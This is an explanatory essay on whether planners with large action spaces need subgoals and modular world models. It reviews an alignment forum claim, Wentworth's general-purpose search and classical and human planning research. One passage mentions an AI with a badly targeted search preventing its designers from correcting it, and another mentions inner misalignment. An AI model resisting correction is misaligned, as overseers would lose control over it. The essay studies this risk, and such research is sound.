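# Modular world models and goal decomposition: are they required for planning with many possible actions?

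## What is the claim, and what does a reader need to follow it?

Planning means choosing actions in advance by predicting where they would lead. An agent with many possible actions and a distant goal has far more possible plans than it can examine, and its world has more detail than it can represent. One way to cope is goal decomposition, in which the agent splits its goal into smaller goals and plans for each. Another is a modular world model, which is roughly knowledge of the world divided into parts that the agent can consult and change one at a time. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, think that a capable planner must have both.

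Suppose a woman in Leeds must be at a wedding in Lisbon on Saturday afternoon. Her *world model* is whatever she uses to predict the results of her actions, such as her knowledge that trains to the airport run every half hour and that the airline turns away passengers without a passport. Her *action space* is the set of actions available to her at one step. At the level of muscles, one action sets many joints at once, so researchers call the action space high-dimensional. If she had only twenty joints and could bend, straighten or hold each of them, she would have 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, actions to choose from at every step. The *horizon* is the number of steps a plan covers. At one step per second, a plan for a ten-hour journey has a horizon of 36,000 steps.

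A traveler planning a trip first aims for a *subgoal*, an intermediate state such as being at the airport by nine with her passport, and leaves the details for later. A *hierarchical planner* likewise chooses subgoals or coarse actions ("take the train") first, then plans the detail of each. A *flat planner* searches over primitive actions, the smallest ones available, all the way to the goal. Much of the traveler's trip involves no planning. For example, she gets from her bed to her front door using a *learned policy*, a trained mapping from situation and goal to action, without comparing alternatives.

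### The claim

In September 2024 Daniel C, a student of applied mathematics who works on the theory of agents, posted *My decomposition of the alignment problem* on LessWrong, a forum where a good deal of alignment research first appears. The post concerns AI systems that divide into three components. One is a world model. Another is *general-purpose search*, a process that takes any goal from a wide class and returns a plan for it. The last is a "targeting process", which picks out something in the world model and hands it to the search as the goal. A reader commented that learning could do nearly everything the search is there to do. Daniel C's reply included a short passage on what a world model must be like before general-purpose search can work with it. The passage makes four assertions:

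1. Breaking goals into subgoals is important for dealing with a high-dimensional action space.
2. Breaking goals into subgoals requires "a high degree of modularity in the world model".
3. *Lazy world modelling*, working out a part of the world model only when the current plan needs it, seems important for planning in a world larger than the agent.
4. Most of these properties are absent from *toy environments*, the small simulated worlds, such as mazes and block-pushing tasks, in which researchers study agents cheaply.

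These claims differ in strength. Daniel C writes "requires" only in the second, but calls subgoals "important" and says lazy modelling "seems important". Still, Daniel C presents all of them as examples of properties that general-purpose search requires and that the models of 2024 seemed to lack, so it is fair to read the whole passage as a claim about requirements.

The assertions also do not stand or fall together. Subgoals might be indispensable even if an agent could choose them with a hopelessly tangled world model. Lazy modelling could matter to an agent that never sets a subgoal. The remark about toy environments is of another kind, since it concerns the evidence: if mazes do not call for these properties, then an agent's success in a maze says little about whether agents need them elsewhere. (Read literally the remark is odd, because lazy modelling is something an agent does and a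 maze cannot have it. The sensible reading is that a maze is small enough for an agent to do well without it.)

The link from subgoals to modularity is the least obvious of the four, but the wedding trip shows why someone might believe it. The traveller can plan her train without thinking about the present she will bring, because the choice of train hardly affects the present. If every detail of the train ride changed the price of the flight, the weather in Lisbon and the contents of her suitcase, she could not tell a good way of reaching the airport from a bad one without working through everything that came after. The subgoal "be at the airport by nine" would then be no easier to plan for than the whole trip.

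Elsewhere, Daniel C describes a world model as modular when most of its components are independent of most others at any given time, and gives the example of someone watching an object on television when the left half of the picture turns solid blue. The viewer concludes that the television has broken and doesn't change their belief about the object. Only a few variables have to change to explain the blue picture, because the viewer's models of televisions and of the object are separate.

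Daniel C gave no derivation or experiment to support the four assertions, so any support has to come from other work. The reader who had raised the objection largely agreed with the assertions, and later in the thread predicted that more computing power and data would make world models more reliable anyway.

### What general-purpose search is

John Wentworth (johnswentworth) had set out the idea of general-purpose search two years earlier in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022). He begins with a colleague whose job included building a prototype of an office, finding housing for thirteen people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. People can take on goals of almost any kind and work out what to do. Wentworth separates search, which takes in a goal and returns a promising plan, from the rest of problem-solving, such as gathering information,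 updating one's model and carrying out the plan.

Many of Wentworth's readers pictured search as what the forum calls "babble and prune", which means proposing whole plans more or less blindly, throwing out the bad ones, and repeating. Wentworth thinks people mostly reason about constraints instead, each of which rules out many plans at once. Suppose someone with a full calendar is planning a trip to the grocery store. Time is a taut constraint, so they consider it first. Location is a slack constraint and can wait, because there are a dozen shops around town. Frozen food has to go straight home, which suggests going at the end of the day. The shopper never compares complete plans with routes and parking spaces filled in.

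This relies on a technique called problem relaxation. The planner drops most of the constraints, solves the easier problem that remains, uses the answer to decide where to look, and then restores the other constraints. In a maze, for example, the planner can ignore the walls. The shortest path from any point to the exit is then a straight line, and its length is a rough estimate of the real distance. A*, a standard path-finding algorithm, uses such estimates. It adds the distance already travelled along each partial route to the estimated distance remaining, and extends the route with the smallest total. A rule of thumb that guides a search in this way is called a heuristic, and relaxation can generate heuristics as they are needed. Wentworth adds that these heuristics tend to depend on the environment and much less on the goal. Straight-line distance helps with most pairs of start and end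 points on a road map, and "check the calendar first" helps a busy person plan a holiday as much as a trip to the shops.

A search can handle subgoals through recursion. A route-finder looking for a way from Los Angeles to Seattle solves smaller path-finding problems, such as how to get from Los Angeles to Sacramento. If the search accepts any start and any destination, it can call itself on these smaller problems without modification. Wentworth calls a search with this property retargetable.

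In the comments under the post, Wentworth makes a claim very close to Daniel C's first assertion. Leon Lang had asked whether finding a solution to each constraint still involves blind proposing, and recalled the chess champion Magnus Carlsen saying that he does search some positions fairly exhaustively. Wentworth replied that blind proposing works well enough on small problems but "scales extremely poorly with dimensionality of the problem", or more exactly, scales poorly as solutions become a smaller fraction of the possibilities. He thinks most of the work is turning one big problem into many low-dimensional ones. That would make decomposition central to efficient search, but his claim is about how much search is needed, which depends on how the problem divides.

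Lang also doubted that "relax the problem" is a clear instruction, because a planner must already see the problem in natural pieces before it can drop one. The shopper can set aside the frozen food only because the shopper already thinks of it as a separate item in the day's plans. Wentworth's account therefore seems to assume a world model with parts, without explaining where the parts come from.

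### Why a trained system might contain one

Designers train an ordinary neural network by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine what it computes, until it performs well. Wentworth argues that training will produce general-purpose search, even though nobody programs it in, because training favors compact solutions. A solution that uses fewer parameters leaves more of them free to vary, so more of the possible networks implement it and training is more likely to find it. If the training problems are varied, the network also needs to be general, and a few general components use fewer parameters than many specialized ones. Recursion strengthens the argument, because a single retargetable search can handle the goal and every subgoal.

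Ivan Vendrov disputed the step about compactness. He thought the usual training methods favour networks with small parameter values rather than networks with short descriptions. He also argued that if most parameters were free, engineers should be able to compress a language model such as GPT-3 by a factor of ten to a hundred, but they managed only about two before performance collapsed. Lucius Bushnaq answered that a factor of two already means a very large region of equivalent networks, that the free directions need not correspond to individual parameters that could be deleted, and that some unpublished mathematics suggested a link between small parameters and short descriptions. The compression figure is also dated, because models with a few billion parameters have since outperformed GPT-3, which had 175 billion, on standard tests, although their makers trained them on much more data and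 did not simply compress the older model.

Vendrov still became more inclined to expect something like A* inside trained networks, because he was now convinced that relaxation is a general source of heuristics. He thought the argument from recursion applied only to networks that feed their results back into themselves, which the transformers behind most language models did not do internally. That limit is less firm now that language models write out long chains of reasoning and read them back.

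Two other arguments reach a similar conclusion without relying on compactness. Thane Ruthenis observed that agents in the real world often meet situations for which they could not have memorised a response, and if failure is fatal, this selects directly for the ability to solve new problems. Wentworth agreed that this was an important omission. Daniel C argues that because an AI is smaller than the world, its world model leaves out many causal connections, and each time it discovers one, it may acquire a new subgoal. For example, when the wedding guest hears that a colleague drives to the airport on Saturdays, asking him for a lift becomes worth pursuing. Almost anything could turn out to be a useful subgoal, so to exploit its discoveries, an agent must already be able to plan for a wide range of goals.

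This last argument seems the most secure of the three because it doesn't depend on a theory of how training works. But it supports only the existence of an ability, which could come from a search or from a learned policy broad enough to accept new goals.

### Three senses of "requirement"

Whether planners require subgoals or modular world models depends on what "require" means, and people who disagree about the claim may be using the word differently.

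A property is required in the *strict* sense if no planner can succeed without it, however much computing power the planner has. Subgoals are not required in this sense. Given a correct world model, a finite action space and a finite horizon, a flat planner with unlimited computing power can try every sequence of actions and keep the best. Modularity is not required either, because a planner could look up everything it needs in one enormous table listing the result of every action in every state, and such a table has no separable parts. Lazy modelling is less clear-cut, because an agent smaller than its world cannot hold a complete model of it. But the agent might settle on one crude model beforehand and never refine it, which would leave things out without being lazy in the sense defined above.

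In the *practical* sense, the property is required if no planner with realistic computing power can succeed without it. This is the most natural reading of Daniel C's passage, which is about "dealing with" large action spaces. It is also harder to make precise, because whether the property is required depends on the problems the planner has to solve. Wentworth concedes that no general-purpose search could efficiently solve every problem that can be stated briefly, since some are, as far as anyone knows, intractable for any method. A practical requirement is therefore always relative to some class of worlds, and the interesting class is the one that contains kitchens, railways and companies.

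The *explicit* sense is stricter about form, because it requires the property to exist as an identifiable component inside the agent. A robot might cross a house by heading for one doorway after another while nothing in its network represents "reach the doorway". It would have subgoals implicitly, in its pattern of behaviour, but not explicitly. Researchers can't tell whether the subgoals are explicit by watching the robot, so they have to examine the network.

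General-purpose search is open to both readings because Wentworth defines it by its inputs and outputs. Oliver Sourbut objected that this definition seems to include the standard matrix formula for fitting a line to data, which produces its answer in a single calculation without weighing alternatives. He would reserve "search" for processes that propose and evaluate options. Under Wentworth's definition, a network that returned good plans for a wide class of goals in one pass would arguably count as general-purpose search even if it didn't propose or evaluate options internally.

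### What alignment researchers hope to gain

Training can give an AI system a different goal from the one its designers intended. This is called the inner alignment problem. If the system contains a search that takes its goal as an input, the designers might be able to find that input and replace the goal with one they choose. *My decomposition of the alignment problem* presents this as a way around the problem, and Daniel C's listed current interests include building a general-purpose search by hand so that people can retarget it. Choosing the goal is still hard, and in the same thread Daniel C warns that a powerful search aimed at a badly chosen goal could lead the AI to prevent its designers from correcting it.

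A second benefit of separable parts is that people might be able to understand them. To direct a search at something in the real world, designers have to know which part of the world model represents it. *An introduction to modular induction*, a forum post from December 2025, starts from this need. It looks for a way to learn world models whose parts people can identify and match to human concepts, while also seeing how they combine into larger ones. Its author doubts that world models learned as ordinary computer programs would be any easier to interpret than ones learned as Turing machines, the simple abstract computers of mathematical theory.

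Both hopes depend on the claim being true in the explicit sense. If a network pursues subgoals only implicitly, there is nowhere to insert a chosen goal, and if a world model's parts are separable only in its behaviour, an inspector can't isolate and read them. The claim could therefore be true in the practical sense, with every capable planner in effect decomposing its goals, and still be of very little use to alignment researchers.

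## When does splitting a goal into subgoals make planning cheaper?

A flat planner with b actions available at every step and a goal d steps away has b^d possible plans, because the choices at each step multiply. Suppose the planner is also given k evenly spaced subgoals, the last of which is the goal itself. Each stretch between subgoals is then d/k steps long and has b^(d/k) possible plans. Because the planner can settle one stretch before it starts the next, the numbers for the stretches add up instead of multiplying, and the total is k·b^(d/k).

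A robot arm with five joints, each driven by a motor with ten settings, has 10^5, or 100,000, possible actions at each step if the planner sets all the joints at once. A 12-step task therefore has (10^5)^12 = 10^60 plans. A computer that checked a billion plans per second would need 10^51 seconds, far longer than the age of the universe (about 4×10^17 seconds). If four subgoals divide the task into three-step stretches that are planned separately, each stretch has (10^5)^3 = 10^15 plans, for a total of 4×10^15. The same computer could check them all in about 46 days.

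The saving is enormous, but 46 days is still too long to wait for an arm to make 12 movements. Subgoals shorten the horizon but don't reduce the number of possible actions at each step. Even with a subgoal at every step, the planner would have to search 100,000 actions each time. A humanoid robot with 20 such joints would have 10^20 actions per step, and the computer would need more than 3,000 years to choose one by search.

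To shrink the action space, the planner has to plan each joint separately, which works only if the best setting for one joint hardly depends on the others. One joint has 10^3 = 1,000 plans over three steps, so five joints and four stretches give 5 × 4 × 1,000 = 20,000 plans, which the computer would check in a fraction of a millisecond.

| Method | Plans to examine |
|---|---|
| Flat search | 10^60 |
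| Four subgoals | 4×10^15 |
| Separate joints, no subgoals | 5×10^12 |
| Four subgoals and separate joints | 20,000 |

In this example, separating the joints saves more computation than setting subgoals. Subgoals help with long horizons, so Daniel C's first assertion, that they are important for dealing with a high-dimensional action space, is mistaken if taken literally. With a subgoal such as "close the gripper", the planner can consider fewer actions by ignoring the shoulder and elbow, but only because closing the gripper doesn't depend on them.

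The figure b^d also overstates the work flat search has to do, because many plans lead to the same state. Breadth-first search examines every state one step away, then every state two steps away, and so on. If it records the states it has visited, it can avoid examining any of them twice, so it examines no more states than the world contains, which may not be many in a small world. The benefit of subgoals therefore depends on which flat planner they are compared with. *Abstracting the Tower of Hanoi* (Knoblock, 1990) studied a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. It found that subgoals reduced the work exponentially compared with breadth-first search. The reduction was smaller compared with depth-first search, which follows one line of play until it gets stuck and then backs up, and it depended on how much backing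 up the problem required.

A bigger gap in the arithmetic is that the formula leaves out the work of finding the subgoals. With three or more actions per step, k·b^(d/k) keeps falling as k rises, all the way to a subgoal at every step. But an agent that knows every intermediate state already has more or less the whole plan. If the arm's planner had to find its four subgoals by searching through sequences of four coarse actions, and had as many coarse actions as detailed ones, it would have to search 10^20 coarse plans, which is 25,000 times as much work as filling in the details afterwards.

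### From exponential to linear

The classical way to get subgoals is to ignore part of the problem. *Automatically Generating Abstractions for Planning* (Knoblock, 1994) gives the example of a robot that moves boxes between rooms. The planner first ignores the doors and works out which box goes where. The intermediate states of this coarse plan become its subgoals. The planner then restores the doors and adds the missing steps between subgoals, such as opening a door before pushing a box through it. Researchers call this *refinement*, and a planner can repeat it over several levels, restoring a few more details each time.

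Using several levels avoids the large search for a coarse plan. Suppose that filling any gap takes about c steps. The top level is a single gap, from start to goal, and its solution has c steps. Each of these becomes a gap at the next level, so the plan there has c^2 steps, and so on until the plan reaches its full length d. The planner fills 1 + c + c^2 + ... + d/c = (d − 1)/(c − 1) gaps and considers b^c candidate plans for each. For the arm, with gaps of three steps, a 27-step plan involves 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 gaps and 1.3×10^16 candidate plans. An 81-step plan involves 40 gaps and 4×10^16 candidates. Tripling the length of the task roughly triples the number of candidates, whereas in flat search it raises the number from 10^135 to 10^405.

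Splitting the goal therefore reduces search from exponential to linear in the length of the solution. Montgomery and Durfee (1993), in *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Distributed Problem Solving*, credit this result to Richard Korf in 1987 and Craig Knoblock in 1991, and add that the time can become logarithmic if several agents work on different parts of the plan at once. But the constant factor is still large because of the arm's action space. The planner must examine 10^15 plans for each gap.

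The number of levels also has to grow with the task. This is easy in the Tower of Hanoi, where each disk can have its own level, but harder in most other problems. If the number of levels is fixed at n, the gaps get longer as the task does, and the amount of search still grows exponentially, although only in the nth root of d.

Knoblock (1991), in *Search reduction in hierarchical problem solving*, identified a set of assumptions sufficient for the linear result, and tested the method both where they hold and where they don't strictly hold. Three conditions matter most: the planner must have good subgoals or be able to find them with little computation, it must be able to reach them in order without undoing earlier ones, and it must be able to refine every coarse plan it makes, since otherwise it will have to discard some and start again. Knoblock had already acknowledged in *A theory of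 abstraction for hierarchical planning* (1990) that such assumptions would be difficult to guarantee in general.

Rubik's Cube shows how the second condition can fail. The natural subgoals are to put the pieces in place one after another, but Korf (1985) observed that even for the 2×2×2 cube, every known method has to disturb pieces already in place. He therefore looked for *macro-actions*, each a sequence of primitive actions. A macro-action can move the finished pieces as long as it puts them back by the end.

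It can be very hard to tell whether a planner can settle a problem's variables one at a time in some order. Bylander (1992), in *Complexity Results for Serial Decomposability*, proved that recognising such problems is PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, and no fast general method is known for any of those.

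Even when a planner can reach its subgoals in order, the stretches between them may interact. For example, how the arm grips a cup in the second stretch may determine whether it can pour in the third. The planner then has to plan those six steps together, with 10^30 possible plans, and the reduction from the other subgoals no longer matters. If all four stretches interact, the planner again has 10^60 possible plans to consider.

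### A hierarchy that makes planning harder

Subgoals can make planning much less efficient. Bäckström and Jonsson (1995), in *Planning with Abstraction Hierarchies can be Exponentially Less Efficient*, constructed a problem where this happens even though every coarse plan can be refined and refinement never undoes what the coarse plan achieved.

Their problem can be pictured as a row of n light switches, arranged in pairs and all off at the start. The goal is to have both switches in the last pair on. The switches in the first pair can be flipped at any time. In every later pair, the left switch can move only while both switches in the preceding pair are on, and the right switch can move only while both of those are off.

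With two pairs, the sensible method is to flip the last pair's right switch while the first pair is still off (one move), then turn on the first pair (two) and flip the last pair's left switch (one), for a total of four moves. Someone who begins with the left switch needs six moves: two to turn on the first pair, one to flip the left switch, two to turn the first pair off again and one to flip the right switch.

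This small difference compounds as the number of switches grows. Let L(n) be the length of the plan with n switches. If the planner starts with the right switch, it needs to turn the preceding pair on only once, so L(n) = 2 + L(n − 2). Since L(2) = 2, the plan has exactly n moves. If it starts with the left switch, it must turn the preceding pair on and then off again. Turning a pair off takes as many moves as turning it on, because both require the same moves with the pair before it. So L(n) = 2 + 2L(n − 2), which gives 2^(n/2+1) − 2. With 20 switches, the first order takes 20 moves and the second takes 2,046. With 40 switches, the first takes 40 moves and the second takes more than two million.

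The two hierarchies behind these plans differ only in which switch of each pair the planner considers first. A flat planner, which uses no hierarchy, does not need to make that choice. Bäckström and Jonsson showed that an ordinary flat planner of the time could solve the problem in polynomial time, using only the rule of thumb of reusing an action already in the plan before adding a new one.

Knoblock had written a program, ALPINE, that builds hierarchies automatically. It checks which conditions can interfere with which others and arranges them in levels so that work on a lower level never disturbs a higher one. On problems such as the robot with its boxes, this took between 0.3 and 4.5 seconds and reduced both the search and the length of the solutions. But the two switches of a pair do not interfere with each other, so ALPINE's rule doesn't determine which goes first, and the program may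 return either the good hierarchy or the disastrous one. Its successor, HIGHPOINT, tests how often coarse plans can be refined and selects the orders in which they usually can. Here refinement always succeeds under both orders, so the tests cannot distinguish the good order from the bad one.

A cleverer program could handle the switches, but no program could handle every such problem efficiently unless P = NP, which would make many problems thought to be intractable easy too. Bäckström and Jonsson proved that choosing an order which permits a shortest plan is NP-hard. They constructed planning problems with two routes to the goal, where the order of the levels determines which route the planner takes. One route has a fixed length, while the length of the other depends on the smallest number of sets that together contain every item on a list. Finding that number is a well-known NP-hard problem.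 Always choosing the right order would therefore require determining which route is shorter. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can always get within a fixed multiple of the shortest plan either.

These are worst cases, and a problem built to defeat planners may not resemble everyday tasks, such as those in a kitchen. Bäckström and Jonsson thought their problem was no less realistic than the Tower of Hanoi, the usual example of the linear result. They have a point, since the shortest solution for m disks takes 2^m − 1 moves, so a method that is linear in the length of the solution is still exponential in the number of disks. They still advised using hierarchies, but with care, as "a tool that may occasionally turn its power against us". Setting subgoals is therefore not sufficient to make planning fast. The planner needs good subgoals, and poor ones can make planning much slower than having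 none.

### When coarse plans fail

Every coarse plan worked in the switch problem, but usually some don't. If the wedding guest plans to fly on Friday evening and then finds that every seat has gone, she has to go back and choose a different coarse plan. Bacchus and Yang studied this problem in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving* after noticing in experiments that abstraction sometimes made their planner slower.

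They calculated the average amount of search when each plan at one level has a probability p of being refinable to the next, and B different refinements to try. If p is 1, the planner never has to backtrack, and the linear result holds. If p is very low, the planner must discard many coarse plans, but it wastes little effort on each because they fail almost immediately. The worst case is at intermediate values of p, where the planner often adds detail to a coarse plan through several levels before the plan fails.

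The threshold is p = 1/B, where a plan has on average one refinement that can itself be refined further. Above it, the number of dead ends can keep growing, and with n levels the computation required increases by a factor of roughly (pB)^(n−1). With ten possible refinements, a one-in-two chance of success and five levels, that factor is 5^4, or 625. As p approaches 1, the computation required falls again because the planner encounters fewer dead ends.

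Planning also takes little computation when p is below 1/B, but this range is of little practical use. Coarse plans typically have many possible refinements, so 1/B is close to zero, and even a hierarchy whose plans often fail will nearly always have a p above 1/B. Adding levels, which made the linear result possible, can then increase the computation needed.

Bacchus and Yang also found that it usually helps if refinement becomes more reliable as the plan gets more detailed, so that plans that fail do so early. Wentworth's busy shopper benefits in the same way by checking the calendar first.

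### Goals that are easy without subgoals

Planning programs solve many standard test problems in seconds, including problems with far too many states to examine them all, even though flat search has so far looked hopeless except in small worlds or contrived cases. Lipovetzky and Geffner's *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems* offers an explanation based on a number called *width*.

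In these test problems, a state is a list of simple facts, such as "block A is on the table" or "the hand is holding block B". Suppose block B lies under a stack and the goal is to have it on the table. The planner can follow a chain of facts: the top block is in the hand, the top block is on the table, the next block is in the hand, and so on down to B. Each link is a single fact, and adding one action to any shortest plan for reaching it gives a shortest plan for the next link. A problem with such a chain has width 1. If some links have to be pairs of facts, the width is 2. In general, the width is the number of facts in the largest link of the best available chain.

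Low width makes a simple search called Iterated Width effective. It runs breadth-first search in rounds. The first round keeps a state only if it makes some fact true for the first time in the search. The second keeps a state only if some pair of facts is true together for the first time, and so on, until the search reaches the goal. *Expressing and Exploiting Subgoal Structure in Classical Planning Using Sketches* (Drexler, Seipp and Geffner, 2024) reports that with N possible facts and a problem of width w, the search expands at most N^w states. A world with 1,000 possible facts can have as many as 2^1000 states, or about 10^301. Iterated Width expands at most 1,000 of them if the width is 1, and at most a million if the width is 2.

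Lipovetzky and Geffner proved that problems of any size in three standard families (stacking blocks, delivering packages, and sliding numbered tiles around a frame) have width at most 2 if the goal is a single fact. They also split test problems from 37 families into 37,921 problems with one goal each. Averaged over the families, 37% were solved in the first round, 51% in the second, and fewer than 12% needed more rounds. Those were concentrated in a few families, including one about a robot bartender.

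Iterated Width solved 34,627 of these problems within two hours each, compared with 8,762 for plain breadth-first search. A planner guided by a heuristic solved 34,849. More than half of the problems come from one family, in which an agent must visit the cells of a grid, and all of those are easy. Iterated Width solved about four-fifths of the rest.

This counts against a strong reading of the claim. Iterated Width is a flat planner that sets no subgoals and uses the goal only to decide when to stop. The chain of facts that keeps the search small exists in the problem, and the planner doesn't need to find or represent it. It does need a description of the world in separate facts, so that it can check whether a state contains a new one. It also has to try every action in each state it expands. For the robot arm, that means 100,000 actions per state, which is a lot but far fewer than 100,000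 to the power of 12.

Most real goals have several conditions, which can serve as subgoals. Lipovetzky and Geffner built a second planner, Serialized Iterated Width, for these goals. It searches until it reaches a state where one more condition holds than before, checks that it won't have to undo any of the conditions achieved so far, and starts a new search from that state. It takes whichever remaining condition it reaches first, so the search that solves the subproblems also determines their order.

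The results were good for such a simple method. It solved 27 of one set of 30 elevator problems, while the planner with a heuristic solved 16. Both solved all 50 block-stacking problems, but the serialised plans averaged 48 steps and the heuristic planner's averaged 123. But the simple method solved none of 20 problems about trucks with limited fuel, where an early delivery can use up fuel that a later one needs, while the heuristic planner solved six.

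According to Drexler and colleagues, taking the nearest condition first fails for two reasons. Sometimes a single condition has high width, so reaching even one is hard, and sometimes the planner achieves conditions in an order that leaves it unable to achieve the rest. For seven families of problems that the simple planner failed on, Drexler and colleagues wrote short lists of rules by hand. Each rule describes a change that counts as progress, such as a decrease in the number of undelivered packages. With these rules as a source of subgoals, the planner can provably solve every problem in the seven families in polynomial time.

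### Relaxed problems as a source of guidance

A planner with no subgoals and no convenient chain of facts can still use relaxation, as Wentworth suggested, to estimate its distance from the goal. But the relaxed problem may also be too hard to solve without guidance. The planner can then relax it again and use the easier problem to guide its search for a solution to the first relaxed problem.

Hansson, Mayer and Valtorta (1992), in *A New Result on the Complexity of Heuristic Estimates*, proved that using a rough estimate of the distance to the goal to compute a better one generally doesn't reduce the total search A* needs to find a shortest solution. They compared two methods. The first takes a rough estimate from a very relaxed problem and uses it directly on the original problem. The second uses the rough estimate to search a moderately relaxed problem, which gives a better estimate to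 use on the original. Apart from ties between equally promising states, the second method examines every state that the first does.

This is because the second method moves work from the original problem to the relaxed one. The better estimate lets the planner skip some states in the original problem that the rough estimate would have made it examine, but the proof shows that the planner must already have examined those states in the relaxed problem while computing the better estimate. By the same argument, any series of successively relaxed problems reduces to two levels, the original and the most detailed relaxed problem that the planner can solve without searching.

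There are two ways around the theorem. One is to solve the relaxed problem with a direct method, such as the formula for straight-line distance in the maze without walls. The other is to relax the problem until it splits into independent pieces, each with a much smaller space to search. The theorem doesn't apply to the second case, but splitting still doesn't guarantee a saving. Hansson and colleagues give an example from the Eight Puzzle, which has eight sliding tiles in a 3×3 frame. The standard heuristic adds up how many squares each tile is from its place. A more accurate one splits the puzzle into a horizontal and a vertical problem and searches both, but using it made the whole search about six times slower. In another test problem, about moving between rooms, an estimate obtained by splitting saved more computation than it took.

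Relaxing a problem therefore doesn't guarantee a useful heuristic. Dropping constraints always produces an estimate, but the estimate is worth computing only if the relaxed problem happens to be easy to solve. A third way an agent might avoid the theorem's limit is to compute an estimate once and reuse it for many goals, because the theorem counts the work for a single problem. Wentworth observes that heuristics depend more on the environment than on the goal, which suggests that such reuse is often possible.

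### The cost of finding the subgoals

*Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2023) notes that finding the best way to divide a task by brute force takes more computation than solving the task, and gives a two-part explanation of why people use subgoals anyway. Subgoals are reusable, so someone who often walks around the same town can learn one convenient landmark and plan many journeys through it. People may also use a rule that takes little computation and picks subgoals that are nearly the best.

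The best subgoal depends on how the planner searches. Correa and colleagues found that, on a simple grid, aiming first for the midpoint of the path reduces the work for breadth-first search but increases it for a planner that moves at random, because random moves would probably have reached the goal without passing through the midpoint.

In a study of which subgoals people choose, 806 participants each learned to navigate one of 30 small networks of eight locations. The locations appeared at random positions around a circle, so distances on the screen didn't help. After 30 journeys, the participants said which location they would aim for on the way from one place to another. Their answers best fitted a measure called betweenness centrality, which is how often a location lies on the shortest paths between other locations. Calculating it exactly takes a lot of computation, but a person could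 estimate it by remembering which places they keep passing through. *Learning to Decompose* reports similar preferences in neural networks trained to navigate such graphs. Participants who chose subgoals more often also tended to take shorter routes, but the correlation was modest (−0.29) and doesn't show that the subgoals were the cause.

Rules learned from repeated journeys don't help with a task someone is attempting for the first time. *Humans Select Subgoals That Balance Immediate and Future Cognitive Costs* (Binder, Mattar and colleagues, 2025) studies such a case with towers of virtual blocks. The builder has to fill a silhouette exactly and can't move a block after placing it, so a careless start can make the tower impossible to finish. A subgoal is a rectangular part of the silhouette to fill next.

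In simulations without subgoals, a search program examined about 1,340 states per tower on average, not counting the towers that some of the other strategies failed to finish. For the largest third of the towers, it examined about 110,000. With the best possible sequence of up to three subgoals, it examined fewer than nine states per tower. But to find that sequence, it had to compare every possible way of dividing the tower, which was infeasible for longer sequences.

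The program did nearly as well by looking only two subgoals ahead, building, and then looking again. It examined about nine states per tower and got stuck on 17% of the towers. When it considered only the next subgoal, it examined about 14 states and got stuck on 68%. But looking two ahead required evaluating about 1,141 candidate subgoals, compared with 111 for looking one ahead. Comparing the nine states with the 1,340 in flat search therefore exaggerates the benefit of subgoals. On an average tower, the planner evaluates almost as many candidates as flat search examines states, and it must also work out how hard each candidate would be. The saving is more convincing for large towers, where flat search takes much more computation.

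People seem to avoid much of this computation by guessing which subgoal is easier to plan. Binder and colleagues offered participants two subgoals of equal size, and 73% of the time participants picked the one that was easier to plan. They decided in about seven seconds, whereas an earlier group had needed about ten to plan just one such subgoal, so they can't have been planning both and comparing. In a further experiment, the two subgoals were about equally hard to plan, but one left the rest of the tower easier to build than the other did. Strategies that consider later subgoals predicted people's choices better than the strategy that considers only the next one.

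The data are consistent with people planning just a few subgoals ahead, but don't establish it. In one group of 100 participants, a model that looks two subgoals ahead predicted choices slightly better than one that divides up the whole tower in advance. In another group of 100, the two did equally well. The experimenters also told participants to use subgoals, so the results don't show whether people would have used them without being told. Binder and colleagues themselves cite studies of other planning tasks in which how far ahead people searched explained differences in performance, without assuming that they set subgoals.

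Subgoals also have a drawback that counting states doesn't measure. Someone who pursues one subgoal at a time can miss an action that would serve two, such as buying the wedding present at the airport. Correa, Callaway and colleagues found in *Compositional subgoal representations* that a model which pursues several subgoals at once explained people's behaviour better than either a one-at-a-time model or a flat search of limited depth. People could pursue only a limited number of subgoals together, and that number varied from person to person.

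## Why would subgoals call for a world model made of separable parts?

Suppose the wedding guest has 40 ways of getting to the airport and 50 presents to choose from. If neither choice affects the other, she can find the best route and the best present by checking 40 + 50 = 90 options. If the best route depends on the present, she has to check 40 × 50 = 2,000 combinations. *My decomposition of the alignment problem* makes the same point about degrees of freedom, the separate choices that make up a solution. It adds that the problem determines whether these choices are independent, so "we don't get to choose the problem factorization".

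Most cases lie somewhere in between. A large present won't fit in a cabin bag, and a traveller who checks in a suitcase has to reach the airport earlier, so the two choices affect each other, but only through whether the present fits. The guest can plan once for each possibility, looking at no more than 2 × 90 = 180 options. If ten such yes-or-no facts linked the choices, planning separately for each case would mean looking at 2^10 × 90 = 92,160 options, and she would do better to go through the 2,000 combinations.

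The guest also has to know which facts matter. If she doesn't know whether the colour of the present affects the trains, she must either check or guess. So a planner can treat two subgoals separately only if the plan for one barely changes what the other needs, and if the planner can tell this from its model. The first condition is about the world, so only the second gives a reason to want a modular world model.

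### Measuring entanglement

Brafman and Domshlak (2006), in *Factored Planning*, worked out how interactions between variables affect the amount of computation needed for planning. They begin with the *causal graph*, which shows how variables affect the planner's ability to change other variables. An arrow runs from one variable to another if some action that changes the second needs the first to have a particular value. A plain line joins two variables if a single action changes both.

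Their example is a rocket that carries two packages between two places. The four variables are the rocket's position, its fuel, and the position of each package. The crew can load a package only if the rocket is in the same place, so an arrow runs from the rocket's position to each package's position. Flying changes the rocket's position and uses up the fuel, so a line joins those two variables. Nothing joins the packages, because moving one doesn't affect whether the rocket can carry the other.

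This graph is a tree, meaning it has no loops, and its *tree-width* is 1. A planner can treat any other graph as a tree if it handles enough variables together. The tree-width, w, is one less than the largest number of variables it must handle at once. A ring of variables has tree-width 2. If every variable is linked to every other, the tree-width is one less than the number of variables.

The other quantity is the *local depth*, δ, which is the smallest number such that some working plan changes no variable more than δ times. If the packages and a fuelled rocket start in the same place, the plan is to load both packages, fly, and unload both. Each package changes twice, and the rocket and the fuel once each, so δ is 2. With eight packages the plan grows from 5 actions to 17, but δ is still 2.

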